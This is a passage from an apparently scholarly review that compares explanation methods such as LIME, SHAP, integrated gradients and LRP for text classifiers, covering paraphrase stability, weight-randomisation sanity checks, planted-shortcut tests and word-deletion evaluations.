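The lists share three of their nine distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. This measure treats "puked" and "vomit" as different words, even though "puked" has taken exactly the place of "vomit". The overlap would rise to 0.44 if the synonym got full credit under the formula that Burger and colleagues propose, and to 0.5 if the two words counted as one.

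Rank-biased overlap gives a more favourable result. It compares the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and gives less weight to each further step:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words of the two lists. With $p = 0.5$, the first word accounts for half the total weight. The six words above give 0.74, so the same pair of explanations looks fairly stable under one measure and very unstable under the other.

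Burger and colleagues ran searches on explanations of DistilBERT using several similarity measures. A search succeeded if it brought the similarity below a threshold. With Jaccard overlap and a threshold of 50%, it succeeded for 88% of the short posts and 98% of the symptom descriptions. Giving credit for synonyms lowered these figures to 0% and 8%. With rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$, they stayed at 40% and 24%. With a version of Kendall's tau that penalises every position where the lists differ, nearly 100% of searches succeeded at every threshold. Burger and colleagues attribute this to LIME's own noise and consider the measure useless for the purpose.

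The fall from 98% to 8% probably overstates how stable LIME is, for two reasons. The corrected measure bases credit on the similarity of word vectors, which is usually above zero even for unrelated words such as "good" and "frog". The texts also came from a search that used the uncorrected measure, and a search that aimed to lower the corrected measure would probably have found more damaging edits.

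The correction also applies less to some of the earlier results. The 2023 search never replaced the top words, so those words couldn't disappear through synonym substitution. Ivankay and colleagues compared scores position by position, so the score for "wattage" was compared with the score for the word it replaced, "power". Their low correlations therefore reflect changes in the scores rather than missing words.

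### Rewording without a search

Three more recent studies changed texts without searching for the worst case. Their scores measure things too different to be combined into a ranking of methods.

In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) inserted the same adjective and noun, such as "delicious" and "bread", into five similar sentence templates from restaurant reviews. They used LIME to explain how a recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews classified each sentence, and repeated this for 200 pairs of words. The standard deviation across the five sentences was only 0.005 for the network's output, but 0.109 for LIME's score for the adjective and 0.062 for its score for the noun.

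LIME's standard deviation for an adjective was 0.109, about a quarter of its average score of 0.441, which is noticeable but far from chaotic. For XPROB, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, the standard deviation was about 15% of the average score. ABELE had the smallest absolute deviation, 0.062, but its scores were so low that this was 45% of their average. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether one divides the deviation by the average score, as Cai and colleagues partly acknowledge.

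The network could also have relied on the adjective to quite different degrees in the five sentences, even though its output was nearly constant. The researchers had chosen adjectives that made the network very confident, and at high confidence, large differences in the internal score produce only tiny differences in probability. For example, a score of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 and a score of 10 becomes 0.99995.

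The second study, *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied SHAP to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet. On film-review sentences from SST-2, the study's "explanation stability score" fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT, from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa and from 0.0061 to 0.0047 for DistilBERT. It also fell for all three models on the longer IMDB reviews.

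The score's name is misleading, because the score averages the cosine similarity between the explanations of *different* texts with the same label rather than comparing each text with its own paraphrase. Suppose the explanations of two favourable reviews are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and after paraphrasing they are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both explanations have changed completely, yet the score is 0 before and after. Low values such as 0.11 are also unsurprising, since two reviews can be favourable for different reasons.

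The fall after paraphrasing is small, though for BERT on SST-2 it was statistically significant ($p = 0.021$). Part of it may come from poor synonyms. Atmakuri and colleagues had rejected WordNet for their own tests because it turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". Sampling noise is also a problem, since Sakib and colleagues ran SHAP with only 100 evaluations per text and acknowledge that their score includes noise from the method.

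*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time. The researchers gave it instructions, a question and passages that might contain the answer. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered some of these blocks and kept only the cases where the output stayed the same. They scored whole blocks rather than words, so their results are weak evidence about highlighted words in a review.

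RISE, Sengupta and colleagues' own method, gives each block credit for the information it adds once all the other blocks are known. In 20 examples, the rankings from removing one block at a time had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between versions of the input, compared with 0.68 for attention and 0.31 for RISE. On a measure of how much duplication splits the credit, where lower is better, attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and removal 0.73. Attention did better than RISE on this measure, although Sengupta and colleagues emphasise that RISE copes well with repetition.

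However, attention did badly when they removed blocks to see which ones mattered. On average, removing the blocks it ranked highest reduced the likelihood of the answer less than removing those it ranked lowest. The results varied widely between examples, but they are a reason not to choose a method just because duplicated text doesn't change its explanations.

Like leave-one-out scores, RISE misses redundant evidence, so if a passage appears twice, both copies get a score of zero. This keeps repetition from inflating the scores, but the passage that contains the answer can also score zero.

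### Did the explanation change, or did the model?

All these tests share a difficulty. The classifier may really use different words in the altered text, and then the explanation ought to change.

Atmakuri and colleagues changed "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical" to "a resplendent, high-spirited musical". Suppose a linear classifier gives "gorgeous" a weight of 0.8 and "high-spirited" 0.4, but gives "resplendent" only 0.1 because it has rarely seen the word. The other words have no weight, and any total above 0.3 counts as favourable. The edit lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.5, so the label stays the same. The correct attribution for the two adjectives changes from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.4), which makes "high-spirited" the most important word. The cosine similarity between the two attributions is 0.65, close to the threshold for a successful attack, even though both explanations are correct.

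Those who regard a changed explanation as a fault assume that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations, an assumption on Jacovi and Goldberg's list. Ivankay and colleagues argue that a doctor who saw two very different explanations for seemingly identical health records would neither understand nor trust the classifier. Sengupta and colleagues go further and state that if the output is unchanged, any change in attribution is instability of the explanation and not a change in the model's behaviour.

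That last claim is too strong. An output is a label or a few probabilities, and a network can reach the same output in many ways. Sengupta and colleagues defend the low rank correlation of RISE by arguing that the method is designed to move credit away from repeated blocks. So they accept that a ranking can change for good reasons while the output stays the same.

The doctor's complaint is more persuasive, but it may be about the classifier. If replacing "gorgeous" with "resplendent" changes what a network relies on, the network is fragile, and a faithful explanation should show this. Even then, the explanation of one text is a risky guide to how the classifier handles similar texts.

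Much of the variation in LIME's explanations also occurs when neither the text nor the model changes, so the objection that the model changed cannot explain all of it. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how much of the rest comes from the model. Gradients and integrated gradients give the same result each time for the same text and model, so their changes must come from the network's response to the new text or from a flaw in how the method describes that response.

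One could separate these two causes by removing words from both versions of the text and measuring how the output changes. In the example, removing "gorgeous" lowers the output by 0.8 and removing "resplendent" lowers it by 0.1, which confirms that the scores should have changed. If removing "resplendent" also lowered the output by 0.8, its score of 0.1 would be wrong and the method would be at fault. For a real network, the test should remove groups of words as well as single words, and it would be subject to the usual doubts about texts with missing words.

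These studies did not make that comparison word by word. Sakib and colleagues came closest by masking the five highest-scoring words in both the original and the paraphrased texts. For BERT on SST-2, their "fidelity" score was 0.020 before paraphrasing and 0.017 after. According to their formula, the score is the average drop in the classifier's confidence, which would mean that the supposedly most important words hardly mattered in either version. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the score as a correlation, which makes the result hard to interpret.

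None of these studies tested LRP, so their results for integrated gradients may not apply to it. LRP has no sampling noise, but that does not show that its scores are stable when the text changes. The closest evidence is Loncour's experiment with "John" and "James", in which LRP ranked the name first whatever the other words were. Nobody has shown whether LRP's scores stay stable when an ordinary review is reworded and the classifier could use several words instead of one.

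## Randomising the model's weights: explanations that stay the same when they should change

The comparisons so far assumed that a good explanation should stay about the same. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers, however, should change a good explanation. If an explanation barely changes, it cannot have depended much on what the model had learned.

### The original test on images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers, where an attribution explanation scores pixels instead of words. They randomised each network's weights one layer at a time, from the output to the input, and compared the new explanation with the original after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which can be memorised but teach a network nothing general.

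Plain gradients changed a lot in these tests, but guided backpropagation, which computes gradients and sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed. Its output looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 2 and 10. With gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 for the last two pixels, gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.6, 4). If random weights change those gradients to −0.5 and −0.2, the scores become (0, 0, −1, −2). The black pixels still score zero and the brightest pixel still has the largest absolute score, but both nonzero scores have changed sign. On real images, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation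 with the original explanation stayed high for absolute scores but fell to about zero for signed ones.

Text differs from images because a word's embedding has no equivalent of a black background, and a token's score is the sum of hundreds of positive and negative products that largely cancel out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, randomising the classification head first and then the encoder's layers from the top down. The median cosine similarity between the old and new integrated gradients was close to zero, so the method passed. The experiment used only about ten sentences, but the result suggests that failures on images don't necessarily carry over to text.

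### Four encoders, four datasets and four methods

Zafar and colleagues ran the larger test on text, comparing explanations from two separately initialised models and from a trained and an untrained model. They built classifiers on BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa for each of four datasets, giving 16 combinations. The datasets were financial headlines, SST-2 sentences, full IMDB reviews, and short biographies that the models sorted into 28 professions.

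For each combination, they trained two models whose classification heads started from different random weights. The two models agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions. To get the "untrained" model, they replaced the first model's trained classification head with a random one. They explained up to 1,000 texts per dataset with gradient saliency, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP.

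The table shows the percentage overlap between the top 25% of tokens in two explanations, averaged over the 16 combinations. The last column counts the combinations in which the two overlaps were within 10 points of each other.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
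| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

The trained model's gradients agree as well with those of a model that has a random head as with those of another trained model. The overlap of 68 between the two trained models therefore doesn't show that they learned to use the same words, even though random lists would overlap by only about 14. It may come entirely from what all three models share, such as the encoder and the text itself. For SHAP, the trained models agree much more with each other than with the untrained one, so at least part of their agreement reflects what they learned.

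Two of the researchers' examples, both using gradient saliency, show how far individual texts can differ from the averages. Two trained models correctly classified a review beginning "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as favourable. Their explanations each had six top tokens but shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20%. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, a trained and an untrained model had the same eight top tokens, including "down", "friday", a comma and a full stop.

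RoBERTa on IMDB was an unusual case. The untrained model was right 51% of the time and apparently gave every review the same label. Its SHAP explanations overlapped with the trained model's by 85%, while those of the two trained models overlapped by only 50%. The overall pattern does not depend on this case. Without it, the average overlaps would be 66% and 25% for SHAP, and both 69% for gradient saliency.

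### How much of the model was random?

The "untrained" models kept much of what training had produced. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned either none of the encoder's layers or the last two, and they randomised only the layers above the encoder. The two classes in SST-2 are about equally common, so a model with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time. The untrained DistilRoBERTa model was right 80% of the time. The untrained BERT model was right only 21% of the time, which means it separated the two classes quite well but swapped their labels.

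The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the untrained model had the same encoder as the first trained model, while the second trained model could differ from the first in two encoder layers. This alone would tend to raise the overlap with the untrained model.

The way a gradient passes through the encoder makes high overlap even more likely. If $h$ is the encoder's output, $g$ is the head and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient is

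$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = J_i^{\top}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}$$

The matrix $J_i$ describes how strongly the encoder's output responds to the token, and it is the same whether the head is trained or random. If the encoder responds much more strongly to one token than to another, the first will usually have the longer gradient, whatever the head's weights are.

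For example, suppose the encoder computes $h = 3e_A + e_B$ from the embeddings $e_A = (1, -1)$ and $e_B = (1, 1)$. One head outputs the first number of $h$ and another outputs the second. With either head, the gradient has length 3 for token A and 1 for token B. The SHAP values, with a missing token's embedding set to zero, are 3 and 1 with the first head but −3 and 1 with the second, so A moves from first to last in the ranking.

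SHAP does better here because its scores keep their signs, and gradient times input would give the same scores. So part of SHAP's lead may come from scoring tokens by vector length in all three gradient-based methods. Zafar and colleagues also tried signed scores but dropped them because they did worse in nearly all the removal tests. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used signed scores for integrated gradients, which probably helps explain why they found almost no similarity after randomisation.

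A gradient that reflects the encoder depends on the model, so it does explain something. But to explain why a review got a particular label, it needs to depend on the layers that assign the label.

Zafar and colleagues also ran removal tests on the untrained models. For BERT on SST-2, the untrained model changed its prediction after they replaced 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. They count this as a failure because they think explanations of an untrained model should be no better than random. That is hard to accept, because an untrained network still computes a definite function, and a faithful explanation of that function should beat a random order. The result better supports their practical advice to report removal scores for an untrained model alongside those for the trained one. Otherwise, a reader may take a good score as evidence that the classifier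 has learned something sensible.

### The charge against LRP

Zafar and colleagues did not test LRP, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) had already done so on images in *When Explanations Lie*. They examined several methods that use special rules to send relevance backwards through a network. When they randomised the later layers, most of these methods, including several forms of LRP, gave almost the same explanation as before. This is a serious problem because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

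The methods also gave almost the same explanation for different classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, one form of LRP highlighted nearly the same pixels whether Sixt and colleagues used it to explain "Persian cat" or "King Charles spaniel".

They traced the problem to rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as the $z^+$ rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

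The superscript plus means that negative values become zero. For a given input, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the explanation comes from multiplying many such matrices. Each multiplication is a kind of weighted averaging, and repeating it removes the differences between starting points.

This happens even with two neurons per layer. Suppose each layer passes 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and passes 40% of the second neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for class B starts with all of it on the second.

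| Layers passed | Explanation of class A | Explanation of class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the class hardly affects the explanation because the product of the matrices is close to rank one, meaning that its columns are nearly multiples of a single column. Whatever the starting relevance, the result is roughly that column multiplied by some number. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have finitely many layers, but in simulations the convergence was exponentially fast.

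Negative entries can prevent this. Suppose each layer passes 200% of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below and −100% to the other. The total is conserved, but (1, 0) becomes (2, −1) and then (5, −4), while (0, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and then (−4, 5). The explanations of the two classes move further apart, although the growing positive and negative amounts may help explain why signed rules can give noisy results.

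### Does the charge apply to transformers?

"LRP" in the charge covers several rules, and the theorem does not apply to all of them.

| LRP rule | Contributions it passes back | Convergence to rank one |
|---|---|---|
| $z^+$, also called $\alpha_1\beta_0$ | Positive only | Yes, by the theorem |
| $\alpha_2\beta_1$ | Both, with more weight on positive ones | Yes, in experiments |
| Composite | Both in the final dense layers, then an $\alpha\beta$ rule | Only in the layers with the $\alpha\beta$ rule |
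| LRP-$z$, the epsilon rule without $\epsilon$ | Both, unchanged | No |

Sixt and colleagues treat LRP-$z$ as a gradient method rather than one of the rules they criticise, because it matches gradient times input in simple ReLU networks.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the versions designed for transformers, use the signed epsilon rule in linear layers. Arras and colleagues prove that both can be computed as a modified form of gradient times input. CP-LRP's attention rule uses attention weights, which are never negative, but Ali and colleagues multiply them by the values they act on, which can be negative. So the theorem covers neither method. Their explanations may still depend too little on the later layers, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

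The theorem applies less clearly to Chefer's version, which the French retraining studies used. For linear layers, this version keeps only the contributions in which input times weight is positive, so these layers have the kind of matrix that the theorem is about. But the complete method also uses the gradient of the chosen class, which doesn't converge in the same way, so the method isn't a single chain of such matrices. Its rules for bypass connections and for products of two matrices also allow negative relevance.

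The retraining studies also provide some indirect evidence. If Chefer's version had been as insensitive as the $z^+$ rule was on images, the CamemBERT explanations should have been nearly identical across seeds. They differed a lot, and they still differed somewhat when only the classification head was retrained. So the explanations do depend on the later layers, though not necessarily in the right way.

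Non-negative weights can still make explanations insensitive to randomisation in a more recent image method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes SplitLRP, which rewrites a network as streams with non-negative weights and then applies LRP. Randomising the last three layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, left the ranking of the pixels practically unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. The paper attributes this to very large values that build up in the backward pass and outweigh any change in the last layers.

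### What random weights leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that the randomisation test can mislead. Several of them had helped to introduce LRP in 2015, so they had a stake in the result. They first pointed out that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly on this test but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on another, in which the researchers blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured how far the prediction fell.

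Part of their explanation concerns how researchers compare the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an unfair advantage. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

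The comparison by Zafar and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. A method that produced pure noise would have as little overlap between two trained models as between a trained and an untrained one, so noise can't explain the gap between SHAP's 65 and 29.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network from the top leaves much of its computation intact, so even a perfectly faithful explanation should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the input, the layers above cannot either, and that part's relevance should be low whatever weights the upper layers have. Bypass connections carry information past a randomised layer. When they randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, an image network with many such connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

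Large activations also tend to remain influential after randomisation. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives ten large inputs and ten small ones, with every large input at least ten times the size of every small one. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the small inputs have only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the large ones. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually still dominate the output and the explanation.

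The argument about unresponsive layers applies directly to the experiment by Zafar and colleagues, who put a random head on an intact encoder. The proof about large activations assumes a ReLU network, and BERT uses a different activation function, but the general idea probably holds for BERT too. A faithful method should therefore produce some of the overlap of 69. But this doesn't explain why the explanations from two trained models that agree on nearly all predictions overlap no more than that.

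The reply also doesn't answer the criticism by Sixt and colleagues. They used the same trained network to explain "cat" and then "dog", so their comparison doesn't depend on what random weights preserve. Their criticism is also consistent with the good results in the blurring test. Most pictures in these datasets show one main object, so a map that always highlights that object will do well even if it is the same for every class. On text, such a method would fail on a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot, because it would highlight the same words for both labels.

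Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They softened the abstract for the 2023 conference version, where they warn only that researchers can overinterpret the test if they make it their primary criterion.

### Attempts to repair the test

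In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these faults in two ways. One was to average each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing it with the explanation of the randomised network. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods, and it narrowed the largest gap between methods slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

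The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the explanations before and after randomisation, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of an explanation's scores. A faithful explanation should become more disordered when the network's output does.

This avoids comparing the two maps directly, but it introduces a different problem, because a histogram doesn't record which word received which score. The explanations (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9) contain the same scores and so have the same histogram. If randomisation turned one into the other, $q$ would be 0, indicating no change, even though the most important word's score had fallen from 0.9 to 0.

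The rankings of the ten methods changed a lot with the version of the test, and guided backpropagation even moved ahead of plain gradients. The explanations from all ten changed to some extent when Hedström and colleagues randomised the weights, so every method passes if any change counts. But none did well in absolute terms, and in some settings LRP with the epsilon rule ranked slightly below random scores. These results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how the LRP versions for transformers would do on text.

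Random weights can also give a language model a bias of its own, which complicates the test. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that randomly initialised models of the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 type strongly tend to predict the same token for many different random inputs. A single random network is therefore a poor baseline, because its bias could by chance make an explanation look more or less similar to the original. Researchers should at least repeat the test with many random draws. The RoBERTa model that gave all IMDB reviews the same label shows how much one draw can matter in a classifier.

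A July 2026 survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still describes randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. No randomisation test seems to have been published for CP-LRP, AttnLRP or Chefer's method on text classifiers. An ideal test would randomise the encoder as well as the head, keep the signs of the scores, and include a second trained model for comparison.

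Changing what a model has learned may be more informative than destroying it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers on pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One model had to identify the shape and another the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to identify, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, so its success on these pictures suggests that the choice of images contributed to that failure.

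The same design would work for text. One could write sentences that each contain a name and a colour, then train one classifier to sort them by name and another to sort them by colour. Both classifiers would start from the same encoder and use the same texts, so a method whose top-ranked word did not change from the name to the colour would be unfaithful to at least one of them.

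## Tests with a known answer and tests that remove words

Loncour and colleagues knew the right answer in the experiment with "John" and "James", so they could check whether an explanation was correct, which no measure of stability allows. Ordinary texts have no known answer, so researchers mostly judge explanations of them with removal tests.

### Documents stitched together from different classes

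Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, wanted to test explanations against a correct answer that didn't depend on human judgement. In their example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier has probably learned it as a sign of electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant, but a human annotator did not. Scoring LRP against the annotator would probably penalise it for correctly identifying a word the classifier used.

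Instead, they split test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined ten at a time. A classifier then assigned each mixture to a class. If it chose Middle East politics, for example, the word with the highest score for that class should come from a sentence from a Middle East post.

For their second test, they trained networks to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the word ranked highest should be the subject, "link".

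The table gives the percentage of texts in which the top word was in the right place. The ranges cover five recurrent and convolutional networks for the mixtures and four recurrent networks for the verbs. The verb percentages count only correct predictions.

| Method | Yelp reviews (2 classes) | Newsgroups (20 classes) | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 84–92 | 79–89 | 86–91 |
| LIMSSE | 91–94 | 83–89 | 62–67 |
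| Integrated gradients | 84–90 | 60–89 | 78–90 |
| Leave-one-out | 61–87 | 54–82 | 79–81 |
| Gradient saliency | 61–70 | 25–79 | 19–63 |
| Random word | 66–70 | 19–22 | 27 |

LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues proposed, learns from short runs of up to six words. It did best on the mixtures, but on the verbs it was no better than always choosing the last word before the verb (66–67%), since such short samples often leave out the subject. LRP was among the most consistent methods. Gradient saliency was hardly better than chance on the Yelp reviews, probably because the length of a gradient doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class.

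The answers in these tests are only right on average. A favourable review may contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a good reason to expect a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. The mixtures test only whether the top word comes from the right sentence, so a method that picked an irrelevant word in that sentence would still score a point.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

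Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made the answer more certain by changing what the classifier learned. They took three English datasets (SST-2, IMDB and a collection of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments) and added 20% more examples, each containing artificial tokens that determined the label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- One token decides the label, so "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
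- The same tokens decide the label only if a third token is also present.
- Both tokens are present and their order decides, so "#0 … #1" means class 0 and "#1 … #0" means class 1.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither token alone would predict the label.

They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. The other words therefore didn't help predict these labels, so a faithful explanation should rank the planted tokens first. On ordinary texts, average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

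Each score below is the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted. Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown tokens as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

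Gradient saliency, one of the weakest methods on the document mixtures, is clearly the best here for BERT. It also did badly in the randomisation test by Zafar and colleagues, where its explanations hardly depended on whether the classification head was trained. These results are compatible because the tests require different things of a method. A planted token dominates the prediction, so a method only has to find the token to which the network responds most strongly. On the document mixtures, it also has to tell which class each word supports, because each mixture contains strong evidence for several classes.

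Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's dimensions instead of taking its length, the score for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Changing the baseline from zeros to mask tokens raised the score for integrated gradients on SST-2 with a single planted token from 0.29 to 0.71, so an evaluation of integrated gradients means little unless it states the baseline.

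Success on an easy shortcut also did not reliably predict success on harder ones. With the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted token when the shortcut was a single token, but scored only 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut required a second token. This is a reason for caution about LRP's success with single marker words such as "John". Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP. They also trained each classifier only once, so their results don't show whether the methods would rank the same with a different random seed.

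### A grammatical answer for transformers

In 2025, Arras and colleagues ran the verb test on transformers, using about 29,000 samples built from real sentences. They explained the difference between a model's scores for the two verb forms, so a word was relevant if it favoured "is" over "are" or the reverse. A grammar parser identified the subject. The table shows the percentage of sentences the model got right in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

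| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Gradient saliency | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit also divides up the output score, but it doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' share back to the words. It was the best method for GPT-2, while AttnLRP was the best for Llama and tied for first on BERT-base. The results were the same for the larger version of each model, except that AttnLRP was alone in first place on BERT-large. The model families have very similar components, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why their results differ.

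As in the study by Bastings and colleagues, gradient saliency did well on BERT and gradient times input did badly, even though one study used artificial tokens and the other English grammar. On Llama, gradient saliency was little better than chance. Its success on BERT therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the kind of question, and relying on it for a newer model would be risky.

Even when the answer is known, researchers have to decide how to score an explanation. The best method for each model gave the subject only 22% to 41% of the positive relevance. The rest may be error, or other words may have helped, as "few" did. Another measure required every token outside the subject to have a score of zero or less. Gradient times input scored highest on it, at 50% to 61%, and all the other methods did worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure was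 unsuitable.

The known answer can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark took the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. That study reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, using a measure of how high the subject ranks. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the correct subjects.

The models in these three studies predicted a missing or next word and were not fine-tuned as classifiers, so the evidence about text classification is indirect. None of the studies tested Chefer's version of LRP, and the closest evidence for it is still the experiment with "John" and "James".

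### The first deletion experiments

In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to test LRP on text by removing words. They trained a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80% accuracy, and compared LRP with the squared length of the gradient. They deleted a word by replacing its vector with zeros.

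For posts the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true topic first. For posts it had misclassified, they deleted the words with the lowest scores first. If those low-scoring words really pushed the network away from the true topic, removing them should correct some of the mistakes.

LRP did best in both tests. Accuracy on the correctly classified posts fell fastest with LRP, then with gradients, and slowest with random deletion. On the misclassified posts, deleting words in LRP's order corrected the most mistakes, but the gradient order did worse than random. The gradient score is a squared length and can't be negative, so the lowest scores belong to words that hardly matter, and deleting them changes little. The same researchers found the same pattern with three convolutional networks in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016).

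Most of LRP's lead in 2016 probably came from using signed scores that take the input into account, rather than from its propagation rules. In simple ReLU networks, LRP's epsilon rule is nearly the same as gradient times input, and the two methods performed almost identically on the convolutional networks of Poerner and colleagues. Gradient times input does badly on transformers, so we can't extend these results to BERT.

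LRP's performance in removal tests also depended on its rules for recurrent networks. Poerner and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment by Ancona and colleagues with an LSTM, in which LRP did worse than leave-one-out and gradient times input. The LRP implementation in that experiment sent relevance through the network's gates, which control how much information passes from one step to the next. Poerner and colleagues instead treated the gates as fixed weights and got good results.

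### What a missing word does to the model

The usual objection to removal tests is that incomplete texts are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) refine this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that, for one trained model, removing the words causes the change in output, since nothing else differs. But they object that the size of the change depends on things the model never learned, including its random seed.

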